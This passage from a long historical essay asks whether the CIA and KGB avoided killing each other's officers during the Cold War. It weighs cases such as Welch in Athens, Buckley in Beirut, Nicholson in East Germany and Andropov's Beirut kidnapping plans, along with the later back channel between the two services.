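Defenders of the rule can accept that all of these deaths occurred. The victims were émigrés, defectors, dissidents and agents, and the CIA's targets were politicians. None was a serving officer of the CIA or the KGB killed by the other service, so these cases don't contradict the narrow rule. The executions don't contradict it either, since the Soviet state was punishing its own citizens for treason.

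The difference in treatment appears within single cases. Macmillan recounts that the Soviets expelled Crockett but condemned his agent Filatov to death. In Vienna in 1975, the KGB took only the defector Artamonov, though it knew a good deal about the Americans around him. Its informers in the Austrian police reported that the two American officials who had come to keep an eye on him rarely left their hotel, and after his death Kalugin's men found in his pocket the telephone number of a woman they believed was his CIA handler.

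Artamonov is a difficult case for the view that a rule existed, because he was on the staff of an American intelligence organisation when he died. Someone who believes the rule existed can answer that he wasn't a CIA officer, and that Moscow saw him as a Soviet deserter already under sentence of death. That answer fits how the KGB treated other defectors, but it means that working for American intelligence did not by itself protect anyone.

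Defenders also risk defining the rule to fit the evidence, because excluding every group that suffered killings will always leave a rule that nobody broke. The narrow version is not a recent retreat, though, since in 1976, decades before Kalugin's denial, Hempstone had already limited the understanding to senior officers. But if each side had little to gain from killing the other's officers, we would expect the same victims and the same survivors. The two explanations differ only over an officer whose death would clearly have benefited the other side, such as one who was about to expose a valuable spy and whose colleagues did not yet know what he knew.

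## Which American and Soviet officers were killed, and by whom

American and Soviet officers died violently during the Cold War, and their colleagues often suspected the rival service first. In the best-documented cases before 1991, the evidence points to someone else. The main unresolved case is the killing of a Soviet officer in Peru, about which almost nothing is public.

### Richard Welch, Athens, 1975

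Welch, a Harvard classicist who had joined the CIA in 1951, took over its Athens station in the autumn of 1975. He moved into a villa where American diplomats had lived for years. He and his deputy, Ron Estes, had discussed whether this was safe and agreed that political assassination was not part of Greek culture. In November an English-language newspaper, the *Athens News*, printed his name, address and telephone number, and both men began getting threatening calls at night.

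On the evening of 23 December, Welch and his wife came home from a reception at the ambassador's residence. As they got out at the gate, another car pulled up behind and boxed them in. Three men got out, and one told Welch in Greek to put his hands up and then shot him dead. The fullest account is in *Terror in Athens* (Childress and Flynn 2021), which relies heavily on Estes's memories. Flynn is a 30-year veteran of the CIA.

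At least one of Welch's officers blamed the KGB that night. When Estes told the station's staff what had happened, this officer headed for the weapons room, announcing that he was going to kill the KGB resident, the service's chief in Athens. Colleagues subdued him after a scuffle. Otherwise, he might have broken the narrow rule to avenge a murder that, as far as anyone can tell, the KGB had not committed.

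A little-known Greek group called November 17 claimed responsibility, but few people believed it. The group took its name from the day in 1973 when the military junta crushed a student uprising at the Athens Polytechnic, and it blamed the United States for supporting the junta. A year after the murder, the Paris newspaper *Libération* published the group's account of how it had planned and carried out the attack, and the detail persuaded most observers that the claim was true. In the communiqué, which Intel Today's *CIA Richard Welch’s Assassination* (2017) reproduces, the group also complained that the Greek government and press were helping to spread stories that the KGB, or Welch's enemies inside the CIA, had shot him. A group working for Moscow would also have denied KGB involvement, so the denial is weak evidence.

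Stronger evidence came in 2002, when a bomb went off in the hands of Savvas Xiros, a member of the group, at the port of Piraeus. He quickly named his comrades, and in December 2003 a Greek court convicted 15 of them of other attacks. One had confessed to taking part in Welch's murder, according to the CIA (2011), but the 20-year limit for prosecuting it had passed, so no court has tested the evidence about who killed him. Childress and Flynn think that the group's leader, Alexandros Giotopoulos, most likely fired the shots. Protothema's *November 17* (2025) reported fifty years after the murder that nobody had confirmed who the gunman was, found the pistol or identified the woman believed to have waited in the getaway car. It is still uncertain which members took part, but these gaps give little reason to doubt that the group killed Welch.

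The Moscow Times was therefore wrong when it reported in 1999, three years before the arrests in Greece, that a "Cypriot terrorist group" had killed Welch. The claim may come from an early CIA lead. A former fighter for EOKA, a Greek Cypriot nationalist militia, had been in Athens with a pistol of the same calibre on the night of the murder and had returned to Cyprus the next morning. An officer from the Athens station tracked him down. The man said he was innocent and passed a polygraph test, and the station decided that his visit was a coincidence. Polygraphs are unreliable, but the later confession and the Greek group's detailed claim of responsibility both suggest that he was not involved.

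Another state could still have helped November 17, which carried out its first killing with surprising skill. Some people have suggested that the Stasi, East Germany's security service, trained the group, but Childress and Flynn write that nobody has uncovered evidence of this. They add that such training would have broken an "unspoken rule" under which an adversary's intelligence officers were untouchable. Hempstone reasoned the same way in 1976. But clearing the KGB of this murder on these grounds assumes that it kept the rule, so the murder can't also be used as evidence that it did.

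The group's later victims are better evidence that it acted for its own reasons. It murdered 22 more people, including three American servicemen and a Greek policeman accused of torturing prisoners under the junta. A Greek group with grievances against the junta and its American backers would choose such targets without help from Moscow.

The Soviet bloc may have indirectly helped expose Welch. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had published the names of hundreds of his colleagues, including Welch, in the American magazine *CounterSpy*. Childress and Flynn cite Kalugin's claim that the KGB turned Agee away as a suspected plant, that Cuban intelligence took him on instead, and that he later worked for the Soviets too. But Agee's defenders say Welch's name had already appeared elsewhere in Europe, and Estes is certain that Greek intelligence leaked it to the Athens newspaper. Even if Agee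 was following Cuban or Soviet instructions, no one has shown that the purpose was to get Welch killed.

The CIA estimated that *CounterSpy* and similar publications had revealed the identities of more than a thousand of its officers since the mid-1970s. Anyone who wanted to kill CIA officers could therefore find targets. The KGB also had its own directory of them, so ignorance of their identities doesn't explain why it held back.

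### William Buckley, Beirut, 1984–85

Lebanese militants caused the CIA's heaviest losses in these years. In April 1983 they bombed the American embassy in Beirut and killed 17 Americans. The dead included Robert Ames, the CIA's chief Middle East analyst, and several other CIA officers, according to The Washington Post's *Agency Watched Helplessly* (1986). The CIA's *William F. Buckley* describes the bombing as the deadliest attack in the agency's history.

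Buckley, an expert on terrorism, volunteered to go to Beirut as station chief and rebuild the CIA station after the bombing. He often carried a walkie-talkie and visited the headquarters of Lebanese intelligence almost every day, so he would have been easy to notice and follow. Militants calling themselves Islamic Jihad seized him on his way to work on 16 March 1984. The CIA paid informers, intercepted communications and studied enhanced satellite photographs, and an FBI team searched Beirut for a month, but they were never sure enough of his location to attempt a rescue.

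His captors announced in October 1985 that they had executed him. American officials believed he had died about four months earlier after prolonged torture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hostage Headed Beirut CIA Station*. The CIA dates his death to 3 June 1985. The Washington Post's sources blamed medical neglect as well as torture. His captors were responsible either way, but they had reason to claim an execution, which made his death look like a deliberate act of justice.

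There is no sign that the KGB ordered the kidnapping. The Los Angeles Times reports that the KGB was not involved. The CIA asked the KGB about Buckley directly, and an American source later told The Moscow Times that there was "no evidence they were involved".

Kalugin nevertheless believes that Soviet intelligence bought the transcripts of Buckley's interrogations. A source told The Washington Post that the CIA had "irrefutable" evidence that Buckley had finally broken down and disclosed information about CIA operations, which would have given the Soviets a reason to want the transcripts. But Kalugin had left his post in foreign counterintelligence more than four years before the kidnapping, and he presents the purchase as something he believes, not something he saw. If he is right, the KGB benefited from the torture of a CIA officer without breaking the narrow rule, because it neither ordered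 nor carried out the killing.

### The Soviet hostages in Beirut, 1985

On 30 September 1985 gunmen in Beirut seized four people from the Soviet embassy: cultural attaché Arkady Katkov, commercial attaché Valery Mirikov, press attaché Oleg Spirin and embassy doctor Nikolai Sversky. Within days Katkov's body was found near a wrecked sports stadium. A caller claiming to represent the Islamic Liberation Organization said the group had killed one of its captives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Body of Soviet Envoy Discovered in Beirut; Caller Threatens Embassy*. A second caller threatened to blow up the embassy and spoke of wiping out Soviet diplomats and "members of the KGB".

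The kidnappers wanted Moscow to restrain its ally Syria. According to a CIA memorandum of 15 October, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Terrorism* folder, Syrian troops and allied militias were fighting Sunni Islamists in the northern Lebanese city of Tripoli, and the captors' main demand was that the Syrian troops and militias withdraw. The CIA analysts reported that the captors probably belonged to a sympathetic Sunni group in West Beirut. The fighting in Tripoli is enough to explain the attack, and none of these accounts suggests that the CIA was involved.

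Katkov was 32. Newspapers gave only his diplomatic post, but he could also have been an intelligence officer, since the KGB used such posts as cover. The second caller's threat suggests that the group, or someone using its name, drew little distinction between diplomats and intelligence officers.

The captors freed the other three at the end of October. Stories soon spread in the West that KGB brutality had secured the release, but the details varied. In December the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) relayed a report in London's *Daily Mail* that a KGB unit had abducted 12 Lebanese extremists, killed one and sent his body to their leader. In January 1986 the *Jerusalem Post* reported that the KGB had abducted, mutilated and killed a single relative of a militant leader. In later versions the victim lost an ear or two fingers, and a KGB commando unit called the Alpha Group was responsible.

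Carnegie Endowment's *Alpha Males in Beirut* (2024) traces these retellings and concludes that they were largely invented. Reporters who knew Lebanon gave a more ordinary explanation at the time. Jim Muir of the *Christian Science Monitor* wrote that Syria and friendly Lebanese militias had made a special effort to free the men. Vassili Kolotocha, who became the Soviet ambassador in Beirut the following year, also dismissed the tales in his memoirs, though unlike Muir he may have had a motive to deny a murder.

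The CIA's memorandum partly supports the less dramatic version. Its analysts found the Soviet response cautious, with plenty of diplomacy and no public threats. They thought Moscow might have to assemble a force specially for a rescue, because high-level KGB defectors had indicated that it had no trained counter-terrorist unit for work abroad. That doesn't fit the story of the Alpha Group. But the analysts were writing two weeks before the release, so they can't rule out a later killing. They also reported that a Soviet official had spoken of striking those responsible, and that the Syrians were telling Islamist leaders to expect Soviet retaliation if the hostages weren't freed.

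Yuri Perfiliev, a KGB colonel who had run the service's Beirut station, later told Russian television that the reports of murdered relatives were a KGB bluff to put pressure on the kidnappers. According to RFE/RL's *Kidnapping Of Soviet Diplomats*, he also claimed to have warned a Hezbollah leader that a Soviet missile might accidentally hit Qom, the Iranian city where many of the country's senior clerics lived.

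The timing casts doubt on part of his account. The *Daily Mail* and *Jerusalem Post* stories appeared weeks after the captors had let the men go, so those reports can't have frightened anyone into releasing them. Similar rumours might have spread in Beirut earlier. He is the only source for his story about Qom, although a threat against Iran would have made some sense, because Iran was supporting the Islamists in Tripoli.

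There is much better evidence that the Soviets pressured Syria and made private threats than there is for the mutilation story. Even if the story were true, the victim would have been a Lebanese militant's relative, so it would not be an exception to the rule about CIA and KGB officers.

### Nicholson and Mariotti, East Germany

The death of Major Arthur Nicholson is harder for defenders of a broad rule to dismiss, because a Soviet soldier killed him. Nicholson belonged to the US Military Liaison Mission, a 14-man team based in Potsdam. Under a 1947 agreement, the American and Soviet armies each kept such a mission in the other's zone of occupied Germany, officially for communication. In practice, both sides used them for what *Slain U.S. Major Had One Exploit* (Markham, 1985) called "legally sanctioned espionage".

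On 24 March 1985 Nicholson and his driver, Staff Sergeant Jessie Schatz, followed a convoy of Soviet tanks near Ludwigslust. They were in uniform and unarmed, and their car carried the mission's special plates. They drove up to a tank shed that looked unguarded, and Nicholson got out to photograph it and look through a window. A young Soviet sentry, Sergeant Aleksandr Ryabtsev, came out of the woods and fired. The first shot narrowly missed Schatz, and another hit Nicholson.

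Schatz showed the red cross on his first-aid kit and tried to reach Nicholson, but the sentry kept him in the car at gunpoint. No one gave Nicholson medical attention for about an hour, and by then he was dead. A Soviet colonel who arrived by helicopter asked Schatz why he had shot his own officer, according to Markham's source, a Western intelligence official.

Moscow said that Nicholson had entered a restricted area and ignored the sentry's warnings. Washington said that the sentry had fired without warning and that the shed stood several hundred yards outside the restricted zone. But American officials conceded that the area had been off limits until 20 February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concedes Officer Took Military Photos* (1985). The sentry may not have known that the boundary had moved.

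Whether anyone ordered the shooting is less certain. US Army investigators concluded that the Soviet leadership had "officially condoned, if not directly ordered" the killing (Quinn, *Major Arthur D. Nicholson, Jr. Becomes Last Cold War Casualty*, 2013). The American military still officially considers it a murder (*The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major*, 2026). Markham's source thought instead that the sentry had strayed into the woods and might have fired in panic after finding a stranger beside the tank shed.

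There is good evidence that Moscow condoned the shooting, because the official news agency Tass announced that the sentry had acted properly. The evidence that anyone ordered Nicholson's killing is weaker. He had once given the Soviets a motive by slipping into a tank on New Year's Eve, while the garrison was drunk, and photographing the inside, but Markham's source believed that they never found out. The Soviet embassy said that the sentry had followed military manuals. If so, he was acting on a general instruction to shoot intruders rather than a plan to murder an intelligence officer.

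The American response was mild. The State Department warned against expelling members of the Soviet missions, because a round of expulsions would also have removed the Western missions' people from Potsdam, according to United States Command, Berlin's *Berlin Command Consolidated Historical Review, 1985-86* (1989). The American and Soviet commanders in Germany met within three weeks. In April 1986 their staffs signed an agreement under which the Soviets, following American practice, would give soldiers cards stating that force against liaison teams was "categorically prohibited". The Soviet Union didn't express regret for Nicholson's death until 1988.

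In July 1985, while the talks were still going on, Soviet soldiers rammed a car carrying the American mission's commander, Colonel Roland Lajoie. The new rule did not stop every attack. In September 1987 five Soviets fired on another of the mission's cars and slightly wounded the driver. This time Moscow admitted fault and apologised. The American command's historians thought that even a completely sincere Soviet policy could not fully protect the teams from nervous 19-year-old sentries. Any agreement between commanders, written or unwritten, has this weakness.

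Philippe Mariotti, a French senior non-commissioned officer in the same system, had died a year before Nicholson. He was driving a liaison car at Lettin, near Halle, on 22 March 1984 when an East German army truck hit it. Le Chevron's *Adjudant Chef Mariotti*, a French military tribute, describes the collision as deliberate. The Allied Museum's *Mission Accomplished* reports that the files of the East German security ministry clearly show it was "no ordinary accident". According to Markham, some members of the liaison teams called it a thinly disguised homicide.

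According to the museum, as quoted in the dictionary PONS, the risk of a fatal accident was "recklessly disregarded". This suggests that the East Germans caused the collision to stop or frighten the team, not to kill, but accepted that somebody might die. They could not lawfully expel the missions, because the Soviet army had accredited them. Moscow didn't want to end the arrangement either, since it would have lost the intelligence that its own missions collected in West Germany. Western diplomats said that the Soviet military promised to prevent similar incidents after the French complained.

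Neither death broke the narrow rule against the CIA and KGB killing each other's officers. Nicholson worked for the US Army and was shot by a Soviet army sentry, while Mariotti was French and was killed by East German soldiers. But both men died while collecting intelligence under an arrangement that was supposed to protect them. Their deaths count against the broader claim that Cold War services never physically attacked each other's people, unless there is a reason to exclude them.

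### Soviet deaths that Moscow raised with the CIA

Less is recorded about the deaths of Soviet officers, but the record includes the one case that might directly contradict the narrow rule. The retired CIA official who recalled Soviet suspicions of drugging and kidnapping also told The Moscow Times that one Soviet officer had been killed in Peru, "and they thought we had been too aggressive". He gave no name, date or cause of death. The remark could mean that the Soviets suspected the CIA of killing the officer deliberately, or that they thought an attempt to recruit or seize him had gone wrong. Without more evidence, the death can't be counted as a breach, but because of it nobody can say with certainty that the rule was never broken.

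Leonid Nikitenko's death is better explained. He was a head of KGB counterintelligence who had met CIA officials in East Berlin in October 1990, and he died suddenly on a trip to Brazil in 1991. The KGB was unsure whether he had been murdered and asked the CIA to find out. The CIA checked with its contacts in the Brazilian government and reported that he had died of a heart attack. Leonid Shebarshin, then the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that he believed the Americans and was grateful. His trust is more impressive than the finding, because the CIA had the most obvious reason to hide a murder.

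### Afghanistan and killing by proxy

The war in Afghanistan killed far more people than any of these attacks. After Soviet forces invaded in December 1979, the CIA bought weapons for the Afghan guerrillas fighting them and shipped the arms to Pakistan. Pakistan's military intelligence service trained guerrillas and decided which groups received the arms. From 1986 the supplies included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which one person could carry and fire. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died before the army withdrew in February 1989. Nobody can say how many were killed by weapons the CIA had paid for, but the number was certainly large. Some of the dead were probably KGB personnel, since the KGB also had people in the country.

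Whether supplying a killer breaks a rule against killing depends largely on who chooses the victim. The KGB shared responsibility for Georgi Markov's murder, though a Bulgarian service carried it out, because it provided the means to poison him and its chairman had approved his death. In Afghanistan the CIA intended its weapons to kill Soviet troops, but the guerrillas mostly chose whom to attack. If the CIA had given them a particular Soviet officer's address or travel plans so that they could kill him, that would have been much closer to what the KGB did to Markov.

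Each superpower also armed the other's enemies in open war. Soviet weapons killed Americans in Vietnam, and American weapons later killed Russians in Afghanistan. Neither government stopped the practice, and both evidently accepted such deaths as part of war. This supports the view that any understanding between the CIA and the KGB covered peacetime spying but not battlefields. It also makes the rule much narrower, since the same officer might be safe in Vienna and a legitimate target in Kabul.

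Away from the battlefield, the rule would be almost useless if it made an exception for proxies, because either service could hire someone else to kill the other's officers. The KGB planned to use local Islamic radicals to abduct a CIA officer in Beirut, according to the Los Angeles Times, but cancelled the plan. To be useful, the rule has to treat a murder that a service orders as the service's own act.

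### The deaths side by side

The CIA commemorates officers who die in its service with stars on a Memorial Wall at its headquarters, and it added one for Buckley in 1985. The wall alone can't show whether the rule held, because officers get stars whether they died from enemy action, an accident or a war, and the agency keeps some of the names secret. The agency's note on Welch is more useful because it describes him as the first station chief murdered in a politically motivated assassination. If that is right, the CIA had run stations through almost three decades of rivalry with the Soviet services before anyone assassinated one of its chiefs, and the killers were Greek.

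The table leaves out deaths in Afghanistan and other wars, and it ends before the CIA officer Freddie Woodruff was shot dead in Georgia in 1993. It can't be complete, because either service may have kept some deaths secret or mistaken a murder for an accident.

| Victim and status | Place and date of death | Who was responsible | Did the rival service order it? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
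| Richard Welch, CIA station chief | Athens, December 1975 | November 17, a Greek group | No evidence that it did | Good: detailed claim and a later confession, but no trial for this murder |
| Robert Ames and several other CIA officers | Beirut, April 1983 | Lebanese militants | No evidence that it did | Good on the deaths; less certain on who planned the bombing |
| Philippe Mariotti, French liaison soldier | Near Halle, March 1984 | East German army | No known Soviet order | Good that the collision was deliberate; weaker that anyone meant to kill |
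| Major Arthur Nicholson, US Army liaison officer | Ludwigslust, March 1985 | Soviet army sentry | Not the KGB; investigators suspected approval from above | Good on the shooting; weak on any specific order |
| William Buckley, CIA station chief | Beirut, probably June 1985 | Islamic Jihad | No evidence that it did | Good on the captors; exact cause of death disputed |
| Arkady Katkov, Soviet cultural attaché; intelligence role unconfirmed | Beirut, about 1 October 1985 | Lebanese Islamists | No evidence that it did | Good on the kidnapping; the exact group is disputed |
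| Unnamed Soviet officer | Peru, date unknown | Unknown | Moscow apparently suspected the CIA | Very weak: one anonymous remark |
| Leonid Nikitenko, KGB counterintelligence chief | Brazil, 1991 | Nobody: heart attack | No | Fair: the CIA made the inquiry, and the KGB accepted its answer |

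## Whether fear of retaliation held the services back

The known deaths include no proven case of either service killing the other's officer, but they don't show why. The best evidence about motive comes from a KGB plan to abduct a CIA officer in Beirut, which KGB chairman Yuri Andropov called off. Kalugin, who devised the plan, describes in his memoir how he prepared the abduction and what Andropov said when he stopped it.

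### The Beirut plan of 1977–78

Kalugin worked on the plan for six months in 1977 and 1978. His target was a CIA officer at the American embassy whose official post was military attaché. The KGB had close ties with Palestinian groups in Lebanon, and Kalugin meant to pay Palestinians to seize the man so that nobody would trace the operation to Moscow. Andropov gave preliminary approval in writing.

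The Palestinians began following the American, picked a safe house in the city, and told the KGB that they could kidnap him at any time. They were to ask him the KGB's list of questions "under duress but not outright torture", and the KGB also planned to coach them on how to recruit him. They could threaten him with death, but they had orders not to kill or physically torture him under any circumstances.

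When everything was ready, Kalugin went to Boris Ivanov, the first deputy chief of KGB intelligence. Ivanov insisted on asking Andropov again, although Kalugin pointed out that he already had written permission. They called Andropov on a secure line from the Lubyanka. "A kidnapping!" Andropov said. "Are you crazy?" Kalugin reminded him that he had agreed to it. Andropov replied that perhaps he had, but he was against it now.

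In a call that lasted about a minute, Andropov asked what would happen if the plan went wrong and the Americans found out. He said they would start kidnapping Soviet officers all over the world, and they were better equipped for it than the KGB was. The result would be "a war of intelligence services", which would do Moscow no good. Kalugin answered that the Americans wouldn't find out. Andropov said he didn't trust the Palestinians, and he forbade the operation.

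Kalugin and Andropov both assumed that the CIA would retaliate for a kidnapping if it knew who was responsible. They disagreed only about whether it would know. The American's safety therefore depended on how well Andropov thought the KGB could hide its part.

### What the veto is worth as evidence

The KGB had a chance to attack a serving CIA officer, a motive and a plausible way to hide its role. The one man who could forbid the attack did so because of what the Americans would do to his own people. He didn't appeal to conscience or to the immunity that went with the target's embassy post. His remark that the Americans would "start" kidnapping also implies that he thought they weren't doing it yet and wanted to keep it that way.

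But he didn't mention any understanding with the CIA either, though that would have quickly ended the argument. Fear of reprisal can hold back one side without the other side knowing. Kalugin's story has no known counterpart in which a CIA director called off an attack on a KGB officer for the same reason.

The plan also concerned kidnapping, which the narrow rule doesn't cover. Andropov thought a kidnapping too provocative, and he would probably have thought a murder even more so, but part of his worry applied specifically to kidnapping. A captured KGB officer might reveal secrets, which a murdered one couldn't, and if each side began seizing the other's people, the side that was better at it would benefit. The order not to kill the American also proves little, since the KGB wanted him to answer questions and perhaps to work for it. Such an order wouldn't have guaranteed his life either.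 By Kalugin's account, nobody had meant to kill Artamonov in Vienna, but he died of the sedative.

The story comes from one participant, Kalugin, who reconstructed a brief telephone call years later. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Andropov cancelled the plot at the last minute because he feared a war of attrition with the CIA. But its reporters had interviewed Kalugin and say he devised the plot, so he is probably their source. Their version also differs from his memoir in describing the hired kidnappers as Islamic radicals. Kalugin's account is more credible because it makes him look reckless, and because he had no reason to invent support for an etiquette that he denies existed.

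Andropov's original approval is the strongest evidence in this episode against a firm rule. If the KGB had regarded CIA officers as off limits, its chairman would not have signed the plan, and his staff would not have spent half a year on it. He seems to have thought seriously about retaliation only when Ivanov made him decide a second time. If Ivanov had accepted the written permission, the Palestinians would probably have gone ahead.

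### The plan that Andropov backed in 1970

Andropov had taken the opposite view a few years earlier, according to Ynetnews' *The KGB's Middle East Files*. This Israeli account is based on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly made from the service's documents and brought to Britain in 1992. In 1970, Andropov reportedly asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to approve the abduction of the CIA's station chief in Beirut. The kidnappers would come from the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a militant group whose head of foreign operations, Wadie Haddad, worked with the KGB.

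Andropov assured Brezhnev that nobody would suspect the KGB, because Palestinian groups had recently stepped up their attacks on Americans and the Lebanese and American governments would blame them. Brezhnev agreed on 5 May 1970. Andropov later rejected essentially the same argument when Kalugin made it.

Watchers recorded the American's address and car, and that he walked his black poodle alone. The kidnappers were to drug him and smuggle him into Syria, where the KGB would interrogate him harshly. The interrogation was meant to make him disclose so much that he could not go home and would have to ask for asylum in a socialist country. If he kept silent, they were to kill him. Ynetnews reports that the operation never got under way, probably because he noticed someone following him and took more precautions.

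If this is accurate, no understanding with the CIA protected its station chief in 1970. The KGB's chairman proposed an operation that allowed for the murder of a serving CIA officer, and the Soviet leader approved it, whether or not he knew every detail of the order. The narrow rule went unbroken because the target was careful. According to another account drawn from Mitrokhin's material, the target was the station's deputy chief, and Haddad's men later tried to kill him and failed. That account doesn't make clear whether the KGB ordered the attempt. If it did, the KGB tried to do what the rule forbids.

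It is less clear how far to trust the details. In *The KGB's hidden hand in terrorism*, the intelligence writer Nigel West (2005) reviewed a book that Mitrokhin wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew. West had no doubt that the archive was authentic, but he found it hard to tell the copied documents from Andrew's inferences without constantly checking the endnotes. In one of the book's Beirut stories, the KGB had the PFLP abduct an American academic called Hani Korda in August 1970 because it suspected him of working for the CIA. West tried to confirm the story but found no public record of the incident. In the book Korda kills himself in captivity, whereas in the Israeli account his captors eventually let him go.

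The dates in the Israeli account don't fit together well either. It dates Brezhnev's approval to May 1970, but says the KGB turned to Haddad for the kidnapping soon after Israel tried to kill him that July. It also quotes a report to Brezhnev that it dates to late 1969, but the wording is almost identical to that of a KGB memorandum from 1974. Andropov may have reused the wording, since West quotes a similar phrase from a May 1970 message.

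The 1974 memorandum, which comes from a separate archive, at least confirms the connection with Haddad. In *Haddad (PFLP) contacts*, Andropov (1974) told Brezhnev that the KGB had been in secret contact with Haddad since 1968. Haddad had just described his plans to the KGB's station chief in Lebanon. They included operations against American and Israeli personnel in third countries to learn about their governments' intentions, and "actions" against American and Israeli representatives in Iran, Greece, Ethiopia and Kenya. Haddad wanted special equipment for sabotage.

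Andropov recommended a generally favourable answer, with a separate decision on each delivery to avoid harming Soviet security. The Soviet leadership agreed within three days. The memorandum doesn't mention the 1970 plot or CIA officers, so it can't confirm that Andropov ordered a murder. But it shows that he was willing to equip men who planned to attack American officials, as long as Moscow's part stayed secret.

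Fear of retaliation is consistent with all three decisions. In 1970 and 1974 Andropov expected the Palestinians to be blamed, and he went ahead. By 1978 he no longer trusted them to succeed, and he stopped. Kalugin doesn't explain what changed Andropov's mind. The failure of the earlier plot may have made him distrust hired kidnappers. Another possible reason is the death in March 1978 of Haddad, the Palestinian Andropov had vouched for, but Kalugin doesn't say which group he had hired or whether Haddad died before the telephone call. A limit based on fear of retaliation gave CIA officers little protection from an attack that the KGB thought it could blame on someone else.

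### Warnings after Welch and Buckley

Between the two Beirut plans, the CIA warned the KGB directly. Its officers met the KGB in Vienna in 1976 to ask about Welch's murder and "made it clear we [the agency] won't stand for it", in the fuller wording given in *20 Years of Back Channels Between Intelligence Agencies* (Pincus, 1999). The Moscow Times article is a reprint of this Washington Post report, so the two articles provide only one account of the meeting.

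The warning was vague. The CIA named no penalty, as far as the report shows, and the KGB almost certainly hadn't committed the murder in question. The warning was still useful, because the KGB learned from it that the CIA would suspect Moscow first when one of its station chiefs died violently. After that, the KGB could not safely assume that using local gunmen would keep it out of trouble. The CIA's suspicion was less far-fetched than the angry KGB man in Vienna made it seem, because Andropov had agreed in principle to equip a group that planned to attack Americans in Greece. However, nothing connects that group with Welch's death.

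Andropov's veto came a year or two later, and he gave the reason the CIA would have wanted him to take from the Vienna meeting. But Kalugin doesn't mention the meeting, and the source who told Pincus that the KGB remembered the warning didn't say what the KGB did differently as a result. The order of events is consistent with the warning having worked but doesn't prove that it did.

After militants kidnapped Buckley in 1984, CIA director William Casey ordered another meeting with the KGB in Vienna to find out whether the Soviets could help discover what had happened to Buckley.

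The KGB gave little help, however. The Los Angeles Times noted that the subject was awkward for Moscow, which had once planned to abduct a CIA officer in the same city. If Kalugin is right that the KGB obtained the transcripts of Buckley's interrogation, it also learned much more than it told the Americans. Milton Bearden, who later ran the CIA's Soviet division, recalled that "nothing much came of it for a long time". Such a meeting could prevent a reprisal by establishing that the KGB had not taken Buckley, without helping Buckley himself.

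### Missing officers and suspicious deaths

The Soviets also had suspicions about missing officers and about the officer killed in Peru. The retired CIA official who told Pincus about these suspicions evidently thought the charge of drugging and kidnapping was false. He didn't say how the CIA answered the complaint about Peru or whether the KGB accepted the answer, so it isn't known whether the contact settled that case.

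Many officers who vanished had defected. When a KGB officer disappeared overnight, his residency could not tell at first whether he had gone over to the Americans, died in an accident or been attacked. In later meetings, the KGB politely asked whether the CIA knew anything about a missing officer. If he had defected, the Americans replied that he was "well, has freedom of movement, and is in another country".

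The KGB could tell from that formula that its officer was alive and that nobody was holding him against his will, and it understood that he was living in the United States. It had lost the man and his secrets, but it had no murder or kidnapping to avenge. The CIA didn't have to reveal exactly where he was or what he had told it.

The KGB also had a way to check the CIA's answers. Aldrich Ames, its source inside the CIA, was reporting on the defectors whom the agency had brought to America. The Los Angeles Times suggests that the KGB may have used the CIA's answers to test whether Ames was telling the truth. The comparison would also have tested the CIA, since a false answer would have conflicted with what Ames reported. His reports therefore made the CIA's answers easier to believe, though the Americans at the meeting didn't know about them.

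The clearest success was the CIA's inquiry into the death of Nikitenko, a KGB counterintelligence chief, on a trip to Brazil in 1991. He was one of the KGB officers who used the channel, and a few months earlier he had asked Bearden in East Berlin why so many of his colleagues were defecting. The KGB asked the CIA about his death rather than drawing its own conclusions, and accepted the answer that he had died of a heart attack.

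Shebarshin, the KGB's intelligence chief, said that the Americans had also "shut off any possible suspicion that they were somehow involved". The KGB had reasons besides goodwill to believe them. The death was in a third country, Brazil, where doctors and officials would know what had happened, and lying would have been risky if the KGB had sources there. A lie could also have lost the CIA a useful line of contact. Still, relations were unusually good by 1991, and the same answer might not have persuaded anyone in Moscow ten years earlier.

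This kind of checking matters because a service retaliates for what it believes happened. Officers abroad die of heart attacks and in car crashes, and local militants or criminals murder some of them. If a service mistakes one of these deaths for a killing by its rival and kills someone in return, it starts the exchange both sides wanted to avoid. The rival would see an unprovoked murder and have good reason to strike back.

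Even a small risk of wrongly blaming the other side adds up over a long rivalry. Suppose, for illustration, that the two services together have two unexplained deaths a year, and that each death has a one in ten chance of leading the victim's service to blame its rival wrongly. Over 20 years there would be 40 such deaths, and the chance of no false accusation would be 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent. If asking the other side cut the risk of error to one in a hundred, that chance would rise to about 67 per cent. Not every false accusation would lead to a killing, and a guilty service might lie when asked. But the more seriously a service takes its promise to retaliate, the more it needs a way to check whether its rival was responsible.

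### When the channel opened

Accounts differ on how long the services had a channel for talking to each other. Pincus dates the secret meetings from 1976 and writes that, after the Buckley meeting, the two sides used the channel whenever one of them had a problem. He dates the more formal arrangement under Bearden, which included a secure telephone line, to 1989. In the Los Angeles Times version, the CIA took the first tentative steps in the early 1980s, when Burton Gerber, then head of its Soviet division, and counterintelligence chief David Blee met KGB officials in neutral cities. Only a handful of senior CIA people knew about the meetings. The channel lapsed for several years after the KGB proved unhelpful over Buckley.

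In this version, the KGB tried to revive the meetings. In 1988 Rem Krassilnikov, who ran the KGB department that worked against Americans in Moscow, raised the idea with Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief there. Downing didn't respond, and Krassilnikov thought Downing suspected a trick. The meetings resumed in Helsinki in 1989.

The accounts may differ partly because they define the channel differently. The 1976 meeting could have been a single encounter about one murder, with regular contact beginning only later. The accounts are harder to reconcile for the years after Buckley's kidnapping, when the channel was used as needed according to one and largely inactive according to another. Pincus does record one high-level contact in that period, a dinner in Washington in December 1987 between Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, and Vladimir Kryuchkov of the KGB.

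Whichever date is right, neither source describes a standing line of contact in 1978. If the Palestinians had killed the American by accident, Andropov would have had no established way to persuade the CIA that he had ordered them not to. The successful check on Nikitenko's death came in the Soviet Union's last year. The channel may have kept some late misunderstandings from turning violent, but it can't explain why the two services avoided killing each other's officers in the decades before it opened.

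## What best explains the restraint

CIA and KGB officers were already safe from each other before the two services had any regular way to talk. There are six main explanations, and more than one may be right. All six predict that most officers would come home alive, so we can't use that fact to choose between them. They differ on whom a service would kill, where, and what would make it change its behavior.

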